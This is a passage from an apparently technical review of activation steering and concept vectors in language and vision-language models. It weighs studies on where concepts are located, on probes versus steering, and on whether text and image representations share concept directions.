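A general concept could also be split among narrower atoms. Suppose that conspiracist texts about space combine a general conspiracist direction and a space direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. With one atom for each direction, the coefficients add up to 2. A single atom halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a coefficient of √2 (about 1.41), so the penalty is lower. If the dictionary has enough atoms, training may therefore produce one for conspiracies about space and another for conspiracies about vaccines, but none for conspiracism in general. The "Flat Earth" feature in Llama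 3.1 8B may be one of these narrow atoms.

Even when the right atom exists, it has no label, so someone has to work out what it represents, usually by examining the inputs that activate it.

### A labelled dictionary for models that take pictures

*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, DACO, builds a large set of named concept vectors from pictures and captions, then uses that set to train and label a sparse autoencoder. DACO is designed to make vision-language models refuse harmful requests more reliably.

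They took the concept names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and ended up with 15,661 of them. The examples came from CC-3M, a large collection of captioned pictures. To choose examples for a concept, they used CLIP, a model that puts words and pictures into a common space, to compute two similarities: one between the concept's name and the caption, and one between the name and the picture. They combined the two into a distance:

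- distance = √(−(ln s_image + ln s_text))

A small distance requires both similarities to be fairly high. A pair with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as a pair with 0.5 on both, but it ranks lower because its distance is 1.55 rather than 1.18. The closest pairs became the positive examples, and an equal number from among the most distant became the negative ones. There were more than 400,000 pairs in total.

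Luo and colleagues ran a vision-language model on each picture and caption, recorded the last token's activation at several blocks, and took the difference in means as the concept vector. Difference in means thus works with pictures in the prompt as well as with text. A larger model then rated each concept as desirable or undesirable. These ratings partly match the geometry of the activations. Among the 1 percent of concepts rated most desirable, 72 percent had a nearest neighbour in activation space that was also in that group, compared with 1 percent expected by chance.

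The columns of the autoencoder's decoder started as these vectors instead of random numbers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the decoder had 14,336 columns, so at least 1,325 of the concepts can't have had their own. At one block, a TopK autoencoder could reproduce 90.3 percent of the variation when it started from the concept vectors, compared with 86.5 percent when it started from random numbers.

Training changes the atoms, so their original names may no longer fit, and the researchers relabelled them afterwards. For steering, they averaged the vectors of the most undesirable concepts and, separately, those of the most desirable ones. They labelled an atom undesirable or desirable if its angle to the corresponding average was small enough, and neither otherwise. To inspect individual atoms, they looked up the named concept nearest to each, which gave labels such as "aggressiveness" and "criminal record".

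The trained autoencoder is also faster to use than the original dictionary. Expressing an activation directly as a combination of the named vectors requires solving an optimization problem for every token, which took 0.077 seconds in the reported tests, compared with 0.0017 seconds for the encoder.

DACO's way of choosing examples suits concepts that captions mention and pictures show, such as "taco" or "office building", but is less suited to a stance. A search for pictures and captions close to "conspiracy theorist" would probably return material from debunkers as well as believers, so the resulting vector would represent the topic rather than the stance.

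## What it takes to show that a concept is located in a model

Researchers often move from steering a model to saying where it keeps a concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues, for example, write about where concept-specific features "are stored". Applied to the conspiracist stance, "located in the model" could mean any of four things:

- Readable: a probe can tell from the activations whether the stance is present.
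- Steerable: adding a direction to the activations makes the output show the stance.
- Specific: adding that direction changes the stance and little else.
- Localised: the stance sits at particular blocks or tokens and not at others.

The place where you can read a quantity may not be the place where you can change it. In a car, you can read the speed from the speedometer, but pushing its needle won't make the car go faster. Pressing the accelerator will, but nobody would say the speed is located in the pedal.

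### The usual argument

The usual argument for location has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe can read the concept from the activations at a certain block.
2. Adding the concept vector at that block makes the output show the concept.
3. Therefore, the model represents the concept at that block, along that direction.

The probe's success shows that the concept is readable, and the change in output shows that it is steerable. Neither result shows that the vector changes nothing else, or that other blocks, tokens and directions would work less well. Concluding that the concept is located in a particular part of the model requires evidence of both. The Blue Marble answer is evidence of steerability, and so is a high score on the 512-concept benchmark, because the judge model only checks whether an answer shows the concept.

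Many researchers had tested a proposed location by editing the model there and checking whether its behaviour changed as expected. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gave an early warning about the limits of this test. Even if the behaviour changes as expected, an edit somewhere else might work as well or better.

### One concept, four tokens

Davarmanesh and colleagues showed in a test that a small choice can matter a lot. They used text-only models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt in their data ends with the same four formatting tokens: a marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. All four come after the instruction to play someone, so any of them could carry information about that instruction.

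The researchers kept the prompts, the algorithm (RFM) and the judge the same, and changed only which token supplied the activations. The table shows how often steering succeeded, as a percentage. The last row is for a method that picks a token separately for each block.

| Source of the vector | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
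| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

Steering toward fears succeeded 74.5 percent of the time with vectors from the opening marker and 10.3 percent with vectors from the closing marker. Steering toward moods worked better with the closing marker, succeeding 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the opening one. The original benchmark used the closing marker throughout. Anyone who had tried only that marker might have concluded that the model had no concepts of fears.

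The table shows where the experimenters could extract a good vector, which was at the opening marker for fears and at the closing one for moods. When they steered, they added the vector to every token, so the table doesn't show where the concept is active while the model writes an answer.

### Choosing tokens and blocks by attention

With four tokens and 32 blocks, there are 4³² ways to choose one token per block, or about 18 billion billion. Davarmanesh and colleagues couldn't test them all, so they used attention as a guide. For each block, they chose the token t with the largest value of

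- maxₚ Σⱼ Aₜⱼ(p)

Here p is a prefixed prompt, and the sum is the total attention from token t to the instruction. The idea is that a token that attends heavily to the instruction should differ between the two groups of prompts because of the concept, not for an unrelated reason.

This raised the average from 49.3 to 78.2 percent. For experts it beat the best fixed token by 24 points, so different tokens must be useful at different blocks. The result still depends on how attention is combined across prompts. When the researchers averaged it instead of taking the maximum, success for places fell from 77.9 to 52.7 percent.

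Adding the graded labels, which the researchers call soft labels, raised the average to 94.8 percent, with every class above 91. But in Llama 3.1 70B, soft labels lowered the average from 83.0 to 72.5 percent, and with three times as many training prompts they were only about one point better than ordinary labels. In Llama 3.3 70B, they raised the average from 74.7 to 83.0 percent.

The last step ranks the blocks. Each block runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. For each head and each prefixed prompt, the researchers added up the chosen token's attention to the instruction. They then shuffled the attention values among the positions in the prompt 500 times and counted how often a shuffled total was at least as large as the real one. They called the attention significant if this happened in less than about 1 percent of the shuffles. A block's concept enrichment score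 is the average number of significant results over its heads and prompts.

To test the score, they steered 25 concepts using only the highest-scoring blocks or only the lowest-scoring ones. Steering the high-scoring blocks worked for many more concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, scores were highest at roughly blocks 5 to 20 and near zero at both ends. In Llama 3.3 70B, a small share of the 80 blocks had high scores, mostly early ones. For places and personas, its high-scoring blocks were in two groups, at about blocks 10 to 40 and 65 to 75. In the larger Qwen models, the high scores were near the end.

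This is the study's best evidence for localisation, but it points to a broad region at most. Steering worked best in the 8-billion-parameter model when the researchers steered every block they could, and in the 70-billion-parameter model when they steered about 70 blocks, although steering half the blocks worked nearly as well. Also, the score measures attention to an instruction, and the block that attends to "personify someone who is afraid of marriage" may not be the one that uses the fear when the model answers an ordinary question.

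### Reading and steering at different blocks

If a concept were located in a single block, we would expect probing and steering to work best at the same block. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this with emotions such as joy and anger on three models that take pictures, sound and text. For each block, they measured how well a probe could read the emotion and how much adding a vector at that block alone changed the emotion of the model's text. The table gives the best block for reading and the best for steering, with blocks numbered from 0.

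| Model | Number of blocks | Best for reading | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

At block 27 of the Qwen model, where reading worked best, adding the joy vector raised the probability of joy in the output by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector. Adding it at four earlier blocks together raised the probability by 0.55. The researchers describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares four blocks with one. Adding the vector only at block 18, a middle block, raised the probability by 0.15, with an uncertainty range that just includes zero. The four-block method also worked when the input contained a picture, raising the probability of joy by 0.33 over 102 pictures.

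Wang and colleagues conclude that the best region for steering is the same across architectures, from about half to three quarters of the way through the model. This is weak evidence because they tested only three models, and in one of them, MiniCPM-o, the four-block method raised joy by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a similar split in text models. In one test, a trained probe classified a concept with over 93 percent accuracy at every block, including the first, but steering at early blocks had no effect. Billa predicted steering success much better by applying the model's own readout to the activations at intermediate blocks and checking whether it already produced the right next word. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the best accuracy on this check had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91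 with the largest steering effect. In the 26-block Gemma-2-2B, steering from London toward Paris had no effect at block 13, but at block 22 the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

Both studies found that a probe's accuracy is a bad guide to where steering works, but they differ on which blocks to steer. Billa's steering worked only at blocks where the readout could already find the answer. Wang and colleagues found that steering worked best about four blocks before the emotion word became a likely output, and they argue that later changes come too late. Billa measured a single next word, while Wang and colleagues measured the emotion of a longer text, so the block where a concept is located may depend on what the experimenter asks the model to do with it.

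Wang and colleagues also tested specificity, which few studies do. They added each of five emotion vectors and measured all five emotions in the output. A vector passed if it raised its own emotion by at least 0.15 more than any other. Joy passed in both Qwen and Phi-4, calm passed only in Phi-4, and anger, fear and sadness passed in neither. A sadness vector may therefore steer a model without being specific to sadness.

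### Why failure to steer doesn't show absence

In the test with four tokens, the success rate for fears changed sevenfold even though the model stayed the same. An attempt can therefore fail because the vector was bad, and it can also fail for other reasons even when the model has the concept.

The effect of steering can fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes an attempt to steer happiness at a single block of a language model. Probes detected the change for only a few blocks afterwards, and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of blocks did change the output.

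*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is less reliable when the differences between paired activations point in inconsistent directions across training examples. The average difference is then a poor summary of the concept, even if each individual difference is real.

Evidence can still support the claim that a concept is absent. Billa argues that if even a nonlinear probe can't recover a concept from a block, no steering method will work there. That seems a reasonable working rule, but it requires a good enough probe and examples that contain the concept. A failure across many tokens, blocks, algorithms and coefficients would be much stronger evidence of absence than one failed vector.

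### A stance that is present but unexpressed

A model can also hold information about a stance without expressing it in its answers. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) studied this with partisanship in American politics, which affects how a speaker interprets many subjects. The paper compared the base version of the text model Llama 3.1 8B with the preference-trained version.

The direction came from a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, using activations at block 18 of the trained version. Positive scores correspond to Republican tweets and negative scores to Democratic ones. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is", and projected the resulting activations onto this direction.

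In the raw model, the scores ran from −0.500 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. In the trained version, they ran from −0.011 to 0.388, less than a quarter of that range. The raw model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the Foundation's own voice, whereas the trained version described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. A sparse autoencoder identified five features for recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of them were active on a few prompts in the raw model, but all five were inactive on all 84 prompts in the trained version.

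But the direction was still there. Tam reports that, in earlier work, steering the trained version along it made the model write partisan text and sometimes reverse its stance. Someone who looked only at the model's ordinary answers would have missed the direction.

The comparison has limits. Tam warns that the raw model's scores shouldn't be taken as measures of partisanship, because the probe learned from the trained version. Meta also taught the trained version to follow instructions, so the two versions differ in more than preference training. And if the trained version received its prompts in chat format, ending in the same formatting tokens each time, this alone could have made its activations more alike.

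Tam goes further and says that preference training "severs the causal pathway" from these features to the text. Tam's evidence is that adding single policy features changed what the raw model wrote but left the trained version balanced. But the largest of these additions moved the partisan score by only 1.46, while the largest addition of the full direction moved it by 12. Since the trained version responds to the full direction, preference training seems more likely to have weakened the connection than to have cut it.

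### Probes can pick up correlates

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may be something that only accompanies the concept. With Tam's partisan direction, for example, the feature that contributed most to the trained version's score, on 83 of the 84 prompts, responded to numbered lists, citations and a formal investigative style. Its strongest examples were 18 Republican tweets and 2 Democratic ones, on all sorts of subjects. The trained version writes in a similar style, so it scored as slightly Republican even though its answers were neutral.

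Researchers can guard against correlates by balancing the examples for topic and format, or test for them by steering. If the direction represented only format, adding it should produce more numbered lists without changing the political position. Steering can therefore expose a correlate, provided that someone checks for the correlate as well as the concept. In Tam's case, the reversals of stance show that the full direction represents more than format.

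### Different vectors and different places can steer equally well

Suppose a trait in the output depends only on the projection onto the vector (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.6, 0.8) raises the projection by 1. Adding (1.4, 0.2), which points 45 degrees away, also raises it by 1, because the difference between the two vectors, (0.8, −0.6), is at a right angle to (0.6, 0.8). We therefore can't tell from the trait alone which vector the model uses.

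Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general form. For small changes, a vector v changes the next-token scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of slopes relating each activation number to each token's score. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. They tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two text models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B. Adding random vectors at right angles to the steering vector had little effect on the trait scores. Vectors from difference in means and PCA also had similar effects, even though one pair pointed in nearly opposite directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports low similarity between vectors learned for the same task from different random starts.

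The vectors were less equivalent than this suggests. Venkatesh and Kurapath also found that adding the random vectors moved the next-token scores 54 to 84 percent as far as steering itself did in Llama, and 85 to 105 percent as far in Qwen. If Jv₀ had been zero, the scores would have barely moved. The random vectors changed the output a good deal, but in ways that a classifier for one trait didn't detect. Two vectors that barely affect a trait would also pass a test of equal effect, which may explain the nearly opposite pair. So a successful result doesn't identify a unique direction, but measuring what else each vector changes could rule out many of the alternatives.

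The same problem arises with locations in a model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a text model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose 16 heads and added difference-in-means vectors there, which worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads. This was not good evidence of location, because when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones. Both sets came close to the results of retraining the attention output weights throughout the model. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Editing a single head was enough in five cases, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

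Concept vectors come from the model's own activations, whereas a trained edit may install a behaviour instead of using one that is already there. This is a fair defence of steerability, but not of localisation. Wang and Veitch point out that heads with low probe accuracy may yield noisy vectors, and the low-scoring blocks in the enrichment test could have failed for the same reason.

### Findings that random directions reproduce

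Some evidence for concepts in models is geometric. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the idea of concepts as directions to categories such as "animal". They found that the vectors for a category's members form the corners of a regular shape, and that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

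In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories of random, unrelated objects and got the same shapes and right angles. The full version of the paper reports the same for random vectors from an untrained model. Joy and sadness also came out at right angles to each other, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

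The pattern would appear whether or not the model used the categories, because the analysis first rescales the space in a way that pushes all the word vectors toward right angles. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two of them averages zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√n in a space with n dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

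This objection undermines the geometric findings but not the steering results, because random directions steer badly. In the Qwen2.5-Omni experiment, the joy vector raised joy by 0.55 at the four middle blocks, while a random vector of the same length lowered it by 0.10. Any claim about a concept vector needs at least a comparison with random directions. Passing that comparison shows that the direction matters, though it may also affect other concepts.

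In *Why Representation Engineering Works*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for stable structure across the blocks of Idefics2-8B, a vision-language model. They found that the output of attention had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the leading eigenvector of the attention matrix at every block. But each row of that matrix sums to 1, so a vector of all ones is always an eigenvector, for any picture and any prompt. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this vector can't distinguish one concept from another. The high similarity is therefore not evidence that honesty or any other concept stays in the same place.

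Their scans of particular concepts are more informative. They told the model to describe pictures as an honest or a dishonest person would, used PCA to find a direction, and plotted the projection for each token and block. They did the same for fairness, power and fearlessness. Power stood out most in the upper blocks, while fearlessness shifted in the lower ones. Dishonesty and unfairness became more pronounced with depth. These patterns suggest that abstract attitudes can be read from a model's activations as it processes a picture, and that different attitudes vary differently across the blocks. The scans only record activations, so they can't show which blocks the model relies on when it describes the picture.

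## Whether pictures and words share the same concept vectors

The prompts behind the 512-concept benchmark contain only text. When researchers add vectors made from such prompts to a model that is explaining a photograph, the explanation still changes. The model may have one concept that serves for both pictures and words, or it may have a text concept that affects only how it writes about a picture it has already processed.

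People often conflate three findings. The first is that a probe trained on text also predicts something about pictures (transfer of reading). The second is that a vector learned from text changes what the model does with a picture (transfer of steering). The third and strongest is that a picture expressing the concept moves the activations along the same direction as words expressing it, and that later blocks use that direction in both cases (common origin).

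Neither kind of transfer proves a common origin. The model's answer is always text, so a vector that affects only writing can change it. For example, adding a vector for Chinese would presumably make a model describe any photograph in Chinese, but this wouldn't show that the model had found Chinese in the photograph. Probes can mislead too, because a probe trained on text to detect a stance may respond to pictures of objects that people with that stance often mention.

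### Text vectors that improve answers about pictures

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from text-only models and added them to vision-language models built on those same text models. The three vision-language models were two versions of PaliGemma 2, which Google built on Gemma 2, and Idefics3, which was built on Llama 3.1 8B.

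The vectors stood for broad skills such as counting and judging spatial relations. To make one, the researchers wrote sentences that each contained a marked word expressing the concept. For spatial relations, that would be a word like "above". The vector was the difference in means between the marked words and the other words. The researchers also tried probes and sparse autoencoders, but difference in means worked best overall.

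They then used 500 to 600 questions about pictures to find the best block and steering coefficient, and tested these on 150 other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about spatial relations for each choice of tokens that received the vector.

| Model | No steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
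| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Steering the text tokens helped all three models. Steering the image tokens helped less, and the larger PaliGemma answered one fewer question correctly. With 150 questions, a gain of 2.7 points is four answers, which could easily be chance. So the clearest gains came from changing how the model processed the question, which can work even if pictures and words don't share concept vectors. Adding a vector for spatial relations to the word "left" could make the model draw more of the relevant information from the picture.

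Gan and colleagues got larger gains on other datasets without retuning the block or the coefficient. On CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes, Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8 to 94.0 percent. But before steering, the model had scored higher on Super-CLEVR, a harder dataset, at 66.5 percent, and steering added only two points there. The low starting score on the easier scenes suggests that something other than counting went wrong, perhaps the way the model gave its answers. The researchers also chose the type of token separately for each of these datasets, so the gains don't show whether the vector worked through the picture.

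The vectors were also not very specific, since a vector for attributes such as colour improved answers about spatial relations too. Even so, the study shows a strong form of steering transfer, because the vectors came from models that had never processed a picture and still worked after the vision training.

### A political direction applied to photographs

*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a University of Chicago master's thesis, provides the closest evidence on a stance in pictures. It uses DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists compute from roll-call votes to place members of the US Congress on a scale from liberal to conservative.

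Zhang gave models a prompt for each member of the 116th Congress, ending in "In 2019, [NAME] said that". For each attention head, Zhang fitted a regression to predict the member's score from the activation at the end of the prompt. The most accurate heads together gave a political direction from text alone.

Zhang then gave Qwen3-VL one picture at a time and asked for a one-sentence description. Zhang projected the activations of the image tokens onto the text direction and averaged the results into one score per picture. Across 550 official portraits of members of Congress, this score correlated with the member's voting record at 0.54. For 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, with scores averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58.

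The probe transfers from text to portraits, but it is uncertain what it detects in them. The text prompts named the same politicians shown in the portraits. If the model recognises a face, it may retrieve the person's name and party, and the probe would respond to those. Zhang acknowledges this but argues that the result is still informative, because the same direction also affected how text models judged and rewrote political statements. A direction that partly tracked gender would also produce a correlation, because most women in that Congress were Democrats. Computing the correlation separately within each party and using photographs of unknown people would help rule out these explanations.

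Zhang also applied the probe to 25,000 ordinary photographs. Pictures of cowboys, cattle and gas stations scored as conservative, and pictures of dense cities, public transport and Pride symbols scored as liberal. These scores reflect associations between politics and the things pictured. A photograph of cattle doesn't express a political position, so a high score here is closer to measuring a topic than a stance.

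The thesis then tests steering on the generation of pictures, the reverse of the Blue Marble case. It uses Janus-Pro, which generates both text and pictures with one language model. When the model drew "A politician", steering it in the liberal direction gave softer facial expressions, and steering it in the conservative direction gave a stiffer posture. With a very large coefficient, liberal steering put Hillary Clinton in a high-collared Zhongshan suit among a crowd, and conservative steering put her in a black leather jacket. Steering clearly affects the pictures, but these are a handful of examples without a measured success rate, and they look more like political stereotypes than liberal or conservative interpretations.

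The direction's effect isn't entirely stable on text either. In Llama 3.1 8B, its effect on whether the model called statements liberal or conservative reversed when Zhang steered 32 heads instead of 16, and reversed back with 64. This instability makes the direction weak evidence that pictures and words share one political concept.

### From the image encoder to the answer

Researchers can also change how the model represents the picture and check whether the text changes. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, the image encoder in the vision-language model LLaVA. They chose one feature, set its value by hand for every patch of the picture, and left the language model unchanged.

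In one example, researchers gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As they strengthened a feature that responds to pictures of pencils, the poem first took on the attributes of a pencil and eventually was only about pencils.

The test used 100 features with ten requests each, such as inventing a holiday. The concept appeared in 48.7 percent of the answers, and 42.4 percent both contained the concept and fulfilled the request. With a difference-in-means vector in the encoder, the concept appeared slightly more often, in 53.1 percent of answers, but only 35.8 percent met both conditions.

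A visual feature can therefore determine what the model writes about. But this isn't evidence that pictures and words share a vector, because the feature is a direction in the encoder's activation space and the model produces text in a different space. The connector translates between the two spaces but loses detail. Pach and colleagues report that a feature for golden retrievers can make LLaVA write about dogs of any kind, and that some features have no clear effect on the text.

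Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, turned this translation into a way of naming features. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the vision-language model a white image, which contains nothing to describe.
2. Add one sparse-autoencoder feature to the image encoder's activations at every position.
3. Ask the model what it sees, and use the answer as the feature's name.

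Each name was tested by having an image generator draw pictures from it and measuring whether the feature responded more strongly to those pictures than to random photographs. For Gemma 3, it did in 67.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. The usual method, which shows a model the photographs that activate a feature most and asks what they have in common, reached 72 to 79 percent. Combining the two methods reached 79 to 84 percent. Random vectors of the same length did much worse than real features, so the names depend on the feature.

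Steering can help distinguish between things that often appear together in photographs. Working from photographs, the model named one feature "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but with steering it described a cluster of thin branches with dark berries. Birds often sit on branches, so the photographs made it hard to tell which of the two the feature stood for. Names also improved when Ferrando and colleagues used a larger language model with the same encoder, which suggests that some bad names come from how the language model translates the feature into words, rather than from the feature itself.

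The translation can fail on real photographs too. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows which encoder features are active in the image regions that a text token attends to. In one case, LLaVA-NeXT answered that a cup was on a surface, although a gloved hand was holding it. The model attended to the hand, and features for gloves were active. It answered correctly when asked whether the cup was on a surface or "on a hand with a mitten".

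Lim and colleagues suggest that the word "hand" wasn't well aligned with the visual feature for gloves. This is plausible, but the new question also gave the model a hint, since mentioning a mitten makes the hand a likelier answer. In another case, an optical illusion activated features for both a duck and a rabbit, but the model described only the duck. The paper presents only three cases, too few to show how common such failures are, but they do show that a concept can be active in the encoder without affecting the answer.

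### Where image tokens come to resemble words

If pictures and words share concept vectors, their representations would have to converge somewhere inside the language model. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a model to find out where. They connected CLIP to the text model Gemma 2 2B with a single linear layer and trained only that layer. Because Gemma itself didn't change, they could still use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on its text activations.

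They measured how accurately these text dictionaries could reconstruct the image tokens at each block, how many features the reconstruction needed, and whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched the picture. All three measures settled around block 18 of 26. They conclude that image tokens are poorly aligned with language in the early blocks and become aligned with it from the middle onward.

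Two later studies dispute this. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) stored the activations of words from about three million captions and searched for those nearest to each image token. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted that part of the picture. Averaged over 15 models and all the blocks they studied, 68 percent of image tokens had a fitting word, including tokens at the input. A common older method, which compares image tokens with the model's output vocabulary, found a fitting word for only 24 percent. *LatentLens* found fitting words for fewer tokens in some large models, with 33 to 35 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

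They found that image tokens at the input were more like text activations from around blocks 8 to 16 than text activations at the input, as if the picture's meaning were already partly worked out when it entered the text model. This may explain part of the disagreement, because Venhoff and colleagues compared image tokens only with the dictionary for the same block. A dictionary for an early block would have reconstructed the image tokens badly even if they already had a clear meaning.

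This can't be the whole explanation, because Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, 2026) found early alignment within a single block. They took the vector for a text concept such as "Jupiter" at a given block of Gemma 3, then adjusted an image's pixels until its activations lined up with that vector. When they used the first block, more than half of the resulting images had recognisable features of the intended animals, activities or seasons.

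These studies mostly concern concrete things, and Krojer and colleagues say they didn't test whether the resemblance affects the model's answers. But one of their experiments is evidence about where shared directions come from. They joined frozen text models to DINOv2, an image encoder trained on pictures without any text, and trained only the connector. The image tokens still resembled fitting words. The text models had their directions before they received any pictures, so the connector in these models must have learned to map pictures onto directions that came from text.

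### Emotion vectors learned from pictures alone

Each vector discussed so far came from text alone or pictures alone. A better test is to learn one vector from text and another from pictures for the same concept, then compare and swap them. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

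The researchers used three vision-language models of about 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL. The text vectors came from three sets of generated stories. The picture vectors came from four image collections: two of real faces, one of generated portraits, and one of generated scenes that evoke an emotion. To compute each vector, the researchers averaged the activations for one emotion, subtracted the average over all six emotions, and removed directions along which neutral examples also varied.

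The text and picture vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, or angles of 72 to 81 degrees. They were far from identical, but much more similar than random directions in thousands of dimensions would be.

Even so, picture and text vectors had similar effects when researchers added them to the image tokens while a model processed a photograph of a face. In Qwen3-VL, the picture vectors raised the log-probability of the added emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other five by 1.43. Results were similar for the same model's text vectors and for both kinds of vector in the other two models. Random vectors had almost no effect. In one test, steering with the emotion vectors changed the predicted emotion for 47 percent of the faces but the predicted gender for only 2 percent, so the effect was fairly specific to emotion.

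This is possible if the two vectors share only the part that affects the answer. For example, if each has length one and a projection of 0.5 onto a shared emotion direction, and the remainders are at right angles to each other, their cosine similarity is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Xing and colleagues didn't establish that this is the mechanism. Adding the shared part and the remainders separately could test it.

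Their study still comes closer than the others to showing a common origin. They added the vectors only at image tokens, so attention had to carry the effect to the text before it could change the answer. Removing the directions spanned by the six emotion vectors also reduced the model's ability to recognise emotions much more than removing the same number of random directions. This suggests that the model uses these directions to interpret faces even without steering.

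In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors transfer between text and pictures in models that generate both with the same weights. They made each vector from 100 pairs of sentences or 100 pairs of edited pictures, then added it while the model generated the other kind of output. A judge model checked whether the result had moved toward the intended concept.

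In a model called UniAR, when the middle blocks were steered on pictures, text vectors had 84 percent of the effect that picture vectors had. On text, picture vectors had 74 percent of the effect that text vectors had. Across all three models, emotion transferred best, at 95 percent in both directions. Vectors for size worked well from text to pictures but reached only 32 percent from pictures to text, and vectors for left and right mostly failed.

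Some of these percentages overstate how well the vectors transfer. In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors had 110 and 120 percent of the picture vectors' effect on pictures, mainly because the picture vectors were weak. Those picture vectors had about half the effect that UniAR's had.

The failure for left and right is consistent with the gains that Gan and colleagues found on spatial questions, because the vectors represented different things. Their vector represented spatial relations in general, so it could help with any spatial question, while a vector that distinguishes left from right has to push the output toward one particular side.

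One example from Zeng and colleagues is more like a stance: a vector for formal as opposed to colloquial language. Adding it during picture generation produced more formal clothing and rooms, so an abstract quality of writing can have a sensible visual counterpart. But these models learned to generate words and pictures with shared weights, which makes them unusually likely to share concepts between the two. Llama 3.2 Vision doesn't generate pictures, and its text model was finished before vision was added, so the result may not carry over to it.

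### Why a conspiracy theorist vector may belong wholly to the text model

If researchers extract a conspiracy theorist vector from Llama 3.2 Vision with the usual prompts, which contain no pictures, the cross-attention layers add nothing to the activations. Meta very probably kept the weights of Llama 3.1, the text model it added vision to. If so, the activations are the same in both models, and an algorithm would compute the same vector from either one.

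On this account, when the model receives the Blue Marble photograph and the added vector, the cross-attention layers supply enough information for it to write about the Earth seen from space. The vector pushes the old text blocks toward conspiracist writing, just as it would if someone had typed a question about a photograph of the Earth. Stories about NASA faking such photographs are common in text, so the pixels would only have to supply the subject.

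Pictures and words could still share a concept under this account, because a direction that comes from text can also respond to pictures, as the experiments with frozen text models show for visible things. Meta's training could have led the cross-attention layers to move activations along the conspiracist direction for certain pictures, such as a protester with a sign about a government plot. But training would favour this only where it helped predict the accompanying text, and most captions describe what is in a picture without taking a conspiracist view of it. A plain photograph of the Earth is therefore unlikely to have this effect.

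Even if the vector altered the text tokens' queries and so changed which picture information reaches them, the cause would still be a text concept.

The argument is weaker for Qwen2.5-VL, because joint training with pictures may have changed its text directions or created new ones shared by pictures and words. The best evidence for shared emotion vectors comes partly from a Qwen model, so it doesn't automatically apply to Llama 3.2 Vision.

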